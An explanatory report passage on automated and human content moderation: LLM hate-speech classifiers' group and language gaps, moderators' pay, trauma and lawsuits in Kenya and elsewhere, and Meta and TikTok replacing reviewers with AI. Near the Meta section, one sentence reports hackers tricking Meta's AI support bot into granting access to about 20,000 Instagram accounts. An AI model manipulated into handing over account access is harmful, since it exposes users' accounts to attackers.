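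Wang and Song put the names of seven groups in turn into each of 421 sentence templates, so that only the group changed. For each of four models, they compared the miss rate for one group with the average miss rate for the other six. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups, and DeepSeek missed it 4.4 points more often. A third model had a gap of 1.6 points, and the fourth had no clear gap.

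Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but not the same sentence about women, which its explanation described as personal dislike of an individual. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. Such explanations could mislead moderators who rely on them.

The researchers then added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps for women narrowed to 6.7 and 2.6 points, changes small enough to be due to chance. The definition didn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In some cases its output included the explanation that immigrants were not on the list. A platform that writes its policy as a list of groups could therefore reduce protection for any group left out.

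In Hartmann's audit, by contrast, the commercial services judged posts about women more accurately than posts about any other group. The two studies tested different systems on different text, so a platform can't assume that a new model will have the same weaknesses as the one it replaces. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that most LLMs labelled comments about Jewish people hateful more readily than expected, and comments about gay people less readily, whereas the word "gay" had raised scores in the older services.

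Wang and Song found smaller differences in wrongful flags. One model flagged 10.4% of the harmless examples about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but the gap fell to 3.6 points when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. Of the 13 harmless examples about Black people that the model flagged, 8 used reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. The test set contains such examples for only some groups.

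LLMs still have difficulty judging reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight LLM-based systems, several of them from 2024, on 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or a misogynistic one. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group. Agreement between the systems and the majority judgement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero.

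About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the systems' instructions. WildGuard, which its developers built mainly to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

Changing the policy text improved some systems' results without making them better at telling reclaimed uses from abusive ones. When the researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the change lowered the scores it gave to abusive uses as well as reclaimed ones, so it would probably miss more real abuse. The community's judgements also depended on an assumption about the author, whose identity a platform often doesn't know.

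### Languages other than English

Platforms reply that LLMs will cover more languages and do so more accurately, and Meta plans to extend its systems to nearly everyone online. But a model can officially support a language and still perform poorly on posts in it.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages, using examples that native speakers wrote or checked. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety software. The harmless examples resemble hate, for instance by quoting it to condemn it, so software flags them far more often than it would flag ordinary posts. The table shows the two strongest systems in five of the languages.

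| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: implicit hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| French | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

PolyGuard misses less hate than Qwen3Guard in every language, but it flags more than half of the harmless examples. To compare the systems without a threshold, the researchers estimated how often each one scores a hateful example above a harmless one. Guessing would achieve 50%. In English, Qwen3Guard reached 84% and PolyGuard 87%. Both reached only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi written in Latin letters, although PolyGuard was trained on both languages. Individual native speakers scored 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi on a comparable measure.

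The results partly support the platforms' reply. The average across the other nine languages rose from 65% with a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% with the larger one, so a more capable model helped most of the languages tested. But the larger model barely helped the two worst-served languages, and the gap between best and worst widened. These models check requests to chatbots, and the systems that Meta and TikTok run may do better.

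In an earlier study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) examined the use of multilingual LLMs for moderation and other content analysis. As Sabadin and colleagues summarise it, the models had been trained on far more English than any other language, many languages of the Global South had few resources, and the systems worked substantially better in English. Dialects within a language add to the problem. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three LLMs judge toxicity in 60 language varieties. The models' judgements varied between dialects, and they were even less consistent with human judgements than they were across dialects.

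Missed abuse has had serious consequences in some of these languages. During anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by APC, a network of digital rights groups. The figure comes from a consultancy that Facebook had hired to investigate. Amnesty International reported that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in Ethiopia.

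APC also describes a 2024 test in which investigators submitted 22 advertisements to Meta, in English and four Indian languages, containing abuse of Muslims and calls for their elimination. Meta approved 14, and three more after small changes. Advertisements go through their own review, so the test is only indirect evidence about ordinary posts, but it shows that a company can miss open incitement even when it checks content before publication.

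Sabadin's team also cites the paper on AfriHate, a collection of hate speech data in 15 African languages. The paper describes places in the Global South where platforms hardly moderate at all, and others where keyword matching removes harmless posts because it ignores context.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The best-known review of how one company moderated posts in two languages covers Facebook and Instagram during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. Meta commissioned it from BSR, which advises companies on human rights, after the Oversight Board recommended an independent review that September (Meta, 2022).

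BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (2022) found that Meta removed too much Arabic content relative to the number of users and left up too much rule-breaking content in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

People made mistakes too. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to moderators who didn't know the dialect. A worker at an outsourcing firm added the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, to a block list after consulting a US sanctions list that includes an armed group with a similar name. BSR found no intentional bias but concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression. Access Now, a digital rights group, called Meta's censorship of Palestinian content "fundamentally biased".

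In a passage that Lawfare quotes, BSR attributes the excessive enforcement against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users partly to error and partly to Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations, which include US rules on terrorist organisations. Better software would solve only part of this problem, because a perfectly accurate classifier would still enforce an overly broad reading of the law. BSR published its conclusions without the enforcement data behind them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the over-removal each cause produced.

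BSR made 21 recommendations. Lawfare reports that Meta agreed to carry out ten and parts of four more, said it was assessing whether another six were feasible, and declined one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should affect platforms' policies. Meta has since introduced a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. That should reduce the Hebrew abuse left up, but it does nothing for Arabic posts that Meta wrongly removes. Meta (2025) published a progress update more than three years after the review.

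### What platforms disclose by language

The DSA requires very large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated systems for each official language of the EU's member states. The EU has 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues checked the reports for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy figures by language |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | All 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages |
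| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | By country instead |
| Pinterest | None |

The study is inconsistent about LinkedIn. It credits the platform with figures for 22 languages in one place and criticises it for reporting by country in another. Snapchat said it used countries instead of languages because it generally doesn't track the language of posts, or can't because of the type of content. Pinterest gave no breakdown, probably because most of its content is images.

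Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures. Belgium has three official languages, so a single Belgian figure could combine good results in French with bad ones in Dutch. French speakers in Belgium and France would also be counted separately, even if the same classifier checked their posts.

Even complete figures can show differences between languages that are due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if software had the same true error rate, 10%, in 20 languages and a platform tested 100 examples in each, the best and worst languages would differ by about 11 percentage points on average. To detect a language whose true error rate is five points worse than the others, a platform would need about 800 examples in each. To measure recall, those examples must be actual violations. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule, finding 800 violations in each of 24 languages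 by random sampling would mean labelling 19.2 million posts, so the figures for small languages may rest on few examples.

The breakdown also leaves out much of what researchers have studied. Platforms don't have to report accuracy by dialect, by the group that abuse targets or by the author's own group. Arabic, Turkish and Russian are not official EU languages, although millions of people in the EU speak them. Facebook's report can therefore cover all 24 official languages without giving any figure for Arabic.

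## The work of human moderators and what it does to them

Automated moderation still depends on people, who label training examples, approve entries for matching banks and judge the posts that software can't settle.

### A shift

Moderators work through a queue of reported or flagged posts, deciding whether each post breaks a rule and, if so, which rule. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, report that a decision usually takes about 10 to 30 seconds. At that pace, a moderator makes between 840 and 2,520 decisions in seven hours of reviewing.

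Many of the items moderators review are dull, such as spam, but others are disturbing. In Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators at one company, 77% had seen hate speech at work, 36% had seen people being humiliated and 34% had seen child sexual abuse material.

The employer's software scores the work as it happens. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) lists the usual measures, including tasks completed per hour, accuracy, decision speed, idle time and attendance. The workers it interviewed said these scores affect bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. Some also described months "on the bench", when the firm suspended them without pay but expected them to stay available. AlgorithmWatch found its respondents through Telegram and WhatsApp groups, so their accounts show that these practices exist but not how common they are.

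An accuracy score normally comes from an auditor who rechecks a sample of a moderator's decisions. If the auditor checks 50 a week and the target is 95%, a moderator who disagrees with the auditor three times scores 94% and misses the target. Even a moderator who agrees with the auditor 96% of the time in the long run would miss it by chance in about one week in three.

Posts that are hard to judge make this worse, and automation probably leaves moderators with more of them. Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, told AlgorithmWatch that during the war there the system began sending him very ambiguous posts, many about the conflict. The time and accuracy targets stayed the same, and he said moderators lost bonuses because their scores fell.

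A score like this rewards moderators for guessing what the auditor would choose. Moderators' decisions also train the software, so a guess made in 15 seconds can become a training example.

### Outsourcing, pay and secrecy

Most commercial moderators work for outsourcing firms. The large ones include Accenture, Telus Digital, TaskUs and Teleperformance, which bought its rival Majorel in 2023. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa until 2023 (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*).

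The platform writes the rules and usually supplies the software, while the contractor hires, pays and dismisses the staff. When a moderator complains about the work, the contractor may therefore blame the platform's requirements, and the platform may deny being the employer.

Pay varies widely by country. Moderators suing Meta in Kenya allege that they earned about $2.20 an hour while colleagues in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). TIME's *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya* reported pay as low as $1.50 an hour at Sama in 2022.

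Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, found a similar pay gap. Of the 166 moderators they surveyed in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, 79% earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less. Of the 19 in the Seattle area, 58% earned $90,000 or more. Living costs explain some of the difference. The Seattle moderators were also more likely to work directly for a large technology company (42%, compared with 19% of the others).

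Some contractors recruit across borders for languages that local applicants don't speak. Heyworth's *Wellbeing in Crisis* describes migrants from countries such as Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Somalia who moderate for Meta's contractors in Africa. Many of these migrants had fled the kind of violence they then had to watch. A migrant whose right to stay depends on the job can't easily refuse a task or complain.

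The DSA requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. X's first report, from autumn 2023, listed 2,294 moderators working in English, 81 in German, 52 in French, 20 in Spanish and 2 in Italian. These numbers are three years old and don't show how many hours each person spends on EU posts. Someone who works in two languages can also appear twice.

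Confidentiality agreements limit what moderators can say about their work. Former Sama workers who sued in 2026 filed an exit form that barred them from discussing the company or their work for five years, and a message in which a Sama manager told staff not to comment to journalists and to forward any requests to the press office. Platforms have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, since moderators see private posts and spammers could use the enforcement rules to evade detection. But agreements that cover working conditions also hide those conditions from researchers and job applicants.

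One claimant in an earlier Kenyan case said nobody had warned him at his interview about what he would see. He said that on his first day he reviewed a video of Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, killing five bound men with machetes. He said he stayed because he didn't want to lose a job he had just started.

### What the surveys found

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at one international company that moderates for the entertainment industry, an 80% response rate that is unusually high for research on moderators. Of those surveyed, 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% scored at a level associated with clinical depression.

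In two earlier papers by Spence and colleagues, based on an anonymous online survey, the equivalent figures were 35% and 48%. Moderators harmed by the job may have been more likely to answer an open survey, which would inflate its results. But the company's moderators were also younger than the survey respondents and had been in the job for an average of 21 months, compared with 52.

On a distress scale from 0 to 40, moderators who saw upsetting content every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The two less exposed groups therefore scored almost the same. But moderators reported how often they saw content *they found* distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more posts upsetting, so the link could run both ways.

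Gauthier's team at the University of Washington used questionnaires designed to detect specific disorders, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The international group answered online. In Seattle, trained clinical interviewers also assessed the 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 people who did technical support or data labelling and didn't expect to see disturbing material.

| Above the clinical cut-off, or diagnosed | International moderators (166) | Seattle moderators (19) | Seattle comparison group (26) |
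|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD, by interview | – | 5% | 0% |
| Depression, by questionnaire | 48% | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | – | 16% | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | – | 58% | 27% |
| Physical symptoms such as headaches, by questionnaire | 69% | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 18% | 11% | 38% |

Five of the 19 Seattle moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed only one. If the same proportion held abroad, the rate in the international group would be about 5% instead of 26%. One case in 19 is a weak basis for this estimate, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 26%.

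The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 48% for the 90 people in the international group who reported a qualifying trauma. The figure for moderators as a whole is 26%.

The apparently strongest result in the Seattle comparison is partly a product of the method. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as 1.5 standard deviations more severe, on average, than the comparison group's. But they rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying trauma, which can include disturbing images seen at work. All 19 moderators qualified and only one person in the comparison group did, so nearly everyone in that group scored zero automatically. The moderators' average was also low, at about 5 points out of 80.

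The result for mood disorders is harder to dismiss, although it rests on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues report an eightfold risk, a ratio that required a statistical adjustment because the comparison rate was zero. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed clearly on depression. The moderators' past depression could also have come before the job, since nobody assessed them before they started.

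The daily hours moderators spent on distressing content did not clearly predict PTSD or depression in either group. This doesn't show that exposure is harmless, because most participants spent about two to four hours a day on such material, perhaps because employers capped it, so exposure varied little. Worse workplace culture was associated with more depression in both groups, and people in the international group who told fewer others about their work had more symptoms. Confidentiality agreements could plausibly make that worse.

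Negative thoughts such as "I am a failure" were the best predictor, and they also predicted symptoms three months later. But such thoughts are part of depression, so this is weak evidence about its causes.

Both studies reached moderators at least partly through their employers or contractors. They missed people who had already quit, who may include those the work affected most. Companies that treat staff badly also have little reason to let researchers in, and Spence and DeMarco point out that findings about employees' mental health could expose a company to lawsuits. These omissions probably make the surveys show better conditions than exist across the industry, while unhappy workers' greater willingness to take part has the opposite effect.

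### The Kenyan medical reports

The highest rates come from a lawsuit against Meta. *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* reports that doctors diagnosed PTSD, anxiety and depression in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya, who had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023. Of these moderators, 81% had severe PTSD symptoms, and some reported drug or alcohol misuse, the breakdown of a marriage or paranoia.

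These people were not a random sample of moderators. They were suing over the work, and the diagnoses supported their claim. Some had fled wars, which can cause PTSD on their own, and there was no comparison group of similar workers in other jobs.

Selection can't easily explain all of the high rate of severe symptoms, though. If 81% of the 140 people examined had severe symptoms, that is about 113 people, or 61% of the roughly 185 claimants even if everyone the doctors did not examine was well. If 500 people had worked at the Nairobi office and the other 387 had no symptoms, the rate would still be 23%. Gauthier and colleagues cite general-population studies in which at most 8.4% of people had PTSD within a year.

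This calculation assumes that the diagnoses are right, which the court has yet to test. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the moderators' claims and say that workplace professionals looked after the moderators' mental health. The claimants' lawyers say that the moderators had medical insurance worth about 50,000 shillings (roughly $390), or 75,000 for some, and no dedicated psychiatrists.

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) is a Barcelona hospital's report of a single case of PTSD in a moderator. One case cannot show how common the condition is, but the doctors published it as a medical report and not as evidence for a claim.

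### What might reduce the harm

The simplest idea for protecting moderators is to make images less vivid. In 2019, researchers at Google tested this on people doing real review work, measuring their mood before and after. Showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. A year later, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed paid online workers blurred images and let them uncover parts of each one. This reduced the emotional impact without making the workers slower or less accurate. Neither experiment shows whether the benefit lasts over months of full-time work or prevents illness.

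Turning images grey or blurring them doesn't help moderators who review text, and a moderator who needs to see a detail to apply the rule has to remove the blur. Hash matching spares moderators from watching copies of a video that someone has already judged.

Trying to cheer moderators up has worked less well. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. Those with more than two years' experience reported more stress afterwards. The trial's researchers suggested that long exposure had reduced moderators' capacity for compassion, so superficial comfort backfired.

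Savio's team works for TaskUs and studied the company's training programme, which uses paid time to teach moderators how to calm themselves and cope with stress. The study surveyed 311 moderators who reviewed highly graphic material, up to three times each over roughly their first 16 months. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from other people's suffering) barely changed, from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly.

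TaskUs concludes that moderators in the programme were not at significant risk of growing distress during the study, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The study had no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the training. TaskUs also screens applicants psychologically before hiring them, so its moderators may cope better than most.

Only 131 of the 311 moderators answered the last round of the survey, and the study couldn't establish how many of the rest had quit. Those 131 had started with a lower average score for traumatic stress (20.2) than those who dropped out (about 21.8). Their average rose to 21.2, a change too small to rule out chance. The flat average for the whole group therefore doesn't show this small rise.

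General stress looks worse, with the average rising from 12.0 to 15.1 on a scale from 0 to 40, from the low range into the moderate one. TaskUs added this questionnaire late, so the first and last averages come from entirely different people, and the study couldn't test how any individual's stress changed over the whole period.

Counselling has mixed results. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but did not have less general distress or better wellbeing. People who are struggling may be more likely to seek help, which would hide some of the benefit. 61% of moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health.

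Moderators who worried about whether the service was confidential were clearly worse off on every measure. Distress may make people more suspicious, but moderators also have good reason to hold back if they fear their employer will learn what they say. A service independent of the employer would remove that reason.

None of these studies assigned some moderators a daily limit on graphic content and others no limit. The case for a limit rests on the higher distress among people exposed to such content every day. Gauthier's team recommends limits, longer periods of other work, more supportive teams and training in handling negative thoughts. An employer that tracks tasks per hour could test these measures fairly cheaply, since it already decides who sees what and for how long.

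### The court cases

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators and guaranteed each at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis. An equal split would have been about $4,700 each before legal fees. Facebook also agreed to show moderators videos in black and white and with the sound off by default. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the work had caused the illnesses.

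Moderators in Ireland have sought compensation for PTSD, according to NZ Herald, and a Spanish court ruled that the job caused one moderator's mental illness.

The Kenyan cases could go further, because the plaintiffs are asking a court to decide whether a platform is responsible for its contractor's employees. Nothias, of New York University, traces the cases from May 2022, when Daniel Motaung sued Meta and its contractor Sama. Sama had dismissed him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in trying to organise. He alleges forced labour, human trafficking, inadequate mental health support and union-busting.

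In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi operation. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and many were left without work permits. More than 180 moderators then filed a second case, over unfair dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the new contractor, not to hire former Sama staff. By October Majorel was making its own moderators redundant, according to *Back to court* (2023) by Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the claimants.

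Meta argued that it couldn't be sued in Kenya because it is not based there and did not employ the moderators. The labour court disagreed, and one judge called Meta the moderators' true employer, partly because they did their work on Facebook's software.

In June 2023 the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and ordered Meta to provide them with medical and psychiatric care. Settlement talks began in August and collapsed in October. The moderators' lawyers accused the companies of stalling, while the companies' lawyers told the court that the talks had been going well, according to Africanews' *Kenyan Facebook moderators accuse Meta of not negotiating sincerely* (2023). That December a judge declined to hold Meta in contempt over unpaid wages, finding that it had not breached the order "deliberately and contemptuously" (Reuters, *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*,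 2023).

In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could stand trial in the country, as DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024) reports. According to The Standard's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, the court also lifted the orders that had stopped Sama from making the moderators redundant, because the lower court had set no end date for those orders.

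On 22 April 2026, Kenya's labour court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination, along with several people who had given statements for Sama and the workplace safety authorities (Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026)). O'Hanlon had stated that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators, by then 187 of them, say her statement is misleading. Whether Meta counts as their employer depends largely on how much control it had over their daily work. The court had not yet set a hearing date.

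In August 2026, 30 people who had worked for Sama on Meta projects brought a third case. They want 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) and a ruling that their confidentiality agreements are void. Some of their work was labelling video for AI training, including footage from Meta's smart glasses, and they say much of it was sexual or violent. Sama had announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi in April after losing a Meta contract (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)).

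Moderating posts often overlaps with preparing data for AI. Of the 22 people interviewed for *AURA* (2024), 14 did more than one of three jobs: moderating, labelling data and red-teaming, which means trying to provoke an AI model into producing harmful output. A law that protected only people called moderators would leave out many others who see the same material.

The *Guardian* reported that in April 2025 lawyers were preparing claims for moderators in Accra, Ghana, who checked Meta's content for Majorel. The moderators described depression, anxiety, insomnia and substance abuse. Teleperformance, Majorel's owner, disputed the allegations and pointed to its wellbeing programme and licensed psychologists.

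Moderators have also formed unions. In May 2023, more than 150 people who worked on content for Meta, ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and OpenAI founded an African moderators' union in Nairobi. In April 2025, unions from Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in the same city. An international body suits the industry because platforms can move work from one contractor or country to another, as Meta did after the first Kenyan lawsuit.

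In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights group unconnected to Meta's Oversight Board, called for compensation for the Kenyan workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). Regulation could settle in advance who owes moderators medical care, a question Kenyan courts have been considering since 2022.

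## How AI models are replacing human moderators

Meta and TikTok have cut moderation jobs in several countries since 2024 and handed part of the work to AI models. Most public information about this comes from company announcements, redundancy notices and press reports that rely on unnamed staff. The notices give fairly reliable job counts but don't show who or what took over the work.

### Meta's plan

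In May 2025 Meta wrote that language models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. That November its Dublin contractor, Covalen, told staff it wanted to eliminate about 400 jobs. The Irish Times' *Communications union seeks meeting over proposed job losses at Meta contractor Covalen* (2025) linked this to Meta's announcement a month earlier that new technology would let it cut some moderation roles. About 300 people at Covalen lost their jobs.

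On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would enforce its rules with more advanced AI and rely less on outside vendors. Accenture is one of these vendors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The models would take on repetitive reviews of graphic posts, and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about reports to the police.

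Most of the test results that Meta published with the plan concern fraud. The new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and one of them cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Software has an advantage in detecting fraud because the signs are spread across an account's activity. In Meta's example, someone logs in from a new place, changes the password and edits the profile, and each step looks harmless on its own. A joke about a politician can't be judged from this kind of pattern, so these results are a poor guide to how well the models judge speech.

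On 20 May Meta laid off some 8,000 people, about 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). These totals cover the whole company, so they don't show how many moderation staff left.

Meta had considered going further with Project OT, a January 2026 plan to have AI do much of the company's daily work under the supervision of much smaller teams, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Gergely's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called off a second wave of layoffs, planned for November, the night before the first wave. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Meta dropped the most aggressive part of the plan because the technology did not deliver. Outlook Business reports that Meta told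 Reuters the project was a scenario-planning exercise. Project OT covered office work in general, so its failure is weak evidence about whether models can judge posts. But it suggests that Meta's managers were ready to plan cuts before AI had been shown to be capable of the work.

### Half of human review

On 25 June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing four people, that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. For some types of content, the share could pass 90% by the end of the year.

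Accounts of the report disagree about when AI models took over half of Meta's moderation work. The Decoder puts it in 2025. Two others published on the day of the report put it in 2026: Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* in Ukraine and 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) in China. The later date is almost certainly right, because in March 2026 Meta was still describing the results of "early tests", which would make little sense if the models had taken over half the work the year before.

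A review request is a post or advertisement that would otherwise go to a person. Older software already handled most posts without a moderator, so half of these requests is much less than half of all moderation. It also isn't half the staff, though the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents a share of requests for some content types as a share of employees. Still, if AI went from handling 50% of requests to 90%, the change for moderators would be large. They would go from handling 500 of every 1,000 requests to 100.

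Meta announced a change that would take "the next few years" and reached the halfway point within about three months. It had also promised to deploy each system only after it consistently beat the existing methods, but the tests it cites in its defence began in March. Either Meta had convincing earlier results that it didn't publish, or it moved much of the work while it was still testing. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), people inside the company told the *Financial Times* that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejects this. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI customer support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

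Meta switched from Google's Gemini to Muse Spark during the rollout. Muse Spark is the first in a series of models from Meta's own Superintelligence Labs, so using it means the company doesn't depend on a competitor's updates. According to heise, Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals. These decisions are a sensible source because someone has looked at the posts a second time, but they leave out every post whose author didn't appeal.

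Because of the switch, the average improvements of 13% and 10% over human reviewers that Meta claims may describe Gemini more than Muse Spark. Meta called them its "latest" results in November, but it had given the *Financial Times* the same two figures in June, so it was probably repeating the older results.

Meta and its critics also disagree about the motive. The *Financial Times* sources expect the change to save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's spending on AI. Meta says it wants to use the technology better and isn't doing this to save money.

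### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has closed or reduced moderation teams in one European city after another. The table combines figures from two factsheets by Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large job cuts (Eurofound, 2025; *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland*, 2026), the journalist Dan Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026), and TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* (2026).

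| Place | When | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2024 | 300 |
| Dublin | March 2025 | About 300 at risk |
| Berlin | 2025 | 150 |
| London | August to December 2025 | 300 to 400 |
| Dublin | July and August 2026 | About 300 |

These cuts total roughly 1,400 jobs, mostly in moderation and safety. Dan Israel also mentions cuts at several sites in Asia and Africa. TikTok also laid off staff in Indonesia in 2026, but according to Net Influencer it described those layoffs as a change to its research and development, so they may not belong in the same count.

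In its latest round of cuts in Dublin, on 1 July 2026, TikTok put 667 jobs at risk and proposed 321 new roles that the affected staff could apply for. Some reports give the cut as 667 jobs, while TikTok gives the net loss, about 300. One employee told The Irish Times (2026) that TikTok tested some applicants for the new roles on policies unrelated to their daily work.

The people at risk did more than review posts. An open letter from the workers' union, quoted by Dan Israel, listed staff who write TikTok's rules, experts on particular countries and languages, and specialists in child abuse, violent extremism and self-harm. The Dublin office handles safety for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. In the Irish Examiner's *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland*, a TikTok spokesperson described the plan as a way to strengthen the company's global safety operations and keep its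 teams "scalable and agile".

### The London union ballot

On 22 August 2025 TikTok told its London moderators that it planned to end all moderation work there. They were due to vote seven days later on union recognition, which would have let a union bargain for them, according to *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* by Foxglove, which supports the workers' claims. In December two moderators sent TikTok a legal letter, and by 19 January 2026 lawyers had filed an employment tribunal claim for three former employees. The moderators want the tribunal to declare the redundancies unlawful, give them their jobs back and award them lost pay.

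Channel 103 reports that TikTok calls the claim "baseless" and says the changes were part of a global reorganisation. Under UK law, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it was union activity, so the tribunal would have to decide why TikTok closed the team.

Both sides have some evidence. In June 2025 TikTok announced that it would add more than 500 jobs in the UK that year. According to Foxglove, internal documents from May show that TikTok planned to keep human moderation in London until at least the end of 2025, because some categories needed human judgement. The plan changed within three months, a week before the vote, which looks suspicious. But TikTok had already cut similar teams in the Netherlands, Dublin and Berlin before the vote, so a closure in London fits an existing pattern. Both explanations could be right if TikTok had always intended to close the team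 but brought the date forward because of the vote. Only internal records could show whether it did.

Four more workers filed a second claim on 2 February 2026. They were quality analysts who trained outsourced moderators overseas and checked their decisions. According to Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* (2026), TikTok replaced their team with "AI Data Operations Specialists" and invited them to apply. Foxglove says that every union member who applied was rejected, and that all 11 people left without jobs belonged to the union. If this is accurate, it is stronger evidence of union-busting than the timing of the ballot, because a reorganisation alone doesn't explain why the new team would have no union members. How strong depends on the number of applicants, which Foxglove doesn't give. The August ballot would not have covered any of the four, so their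 case rests on their own union activity and their support for the moderators' campaign.

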